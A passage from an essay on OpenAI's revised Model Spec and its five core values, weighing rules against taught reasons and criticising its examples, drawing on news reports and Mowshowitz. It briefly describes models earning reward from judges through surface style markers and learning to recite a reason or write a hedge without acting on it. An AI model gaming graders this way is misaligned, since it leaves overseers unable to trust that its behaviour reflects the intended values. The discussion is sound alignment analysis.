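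OpenAI's new Model Spec has five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that honesty includes being truthful about the model's uncertainty, and that OpenAI retired much of its detailed style guidance. Style rules are easy for a judge to check, so having fewer of them could reduce the reward for surface markers, depending on how OpenAI's graders apply the broader values. *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), from the Chinese news site ifeng, reports that OpenAI acknowledges its current models do not yet fully reflect the new Spec.

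The argument for teaching reasons is that a rule such as "present both sides" gives the wrong result on a settled question, while a model that understood the rule's purpose could recognise the exception. But a model can learn to recite a reason without acting on it, just as it can learn to write a hedge.

The choice of examples also matters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, criticises many of the new examples because several considerations point to the same answer, so they do not teach the model what to do in difficult cases. For instance, a model can learn to say that vaccines do not cause autism either by following the evidence or by repeating what health authorities say. To teach it the difference, OpenAI would need an example in which new studies have made the official advice out of date.
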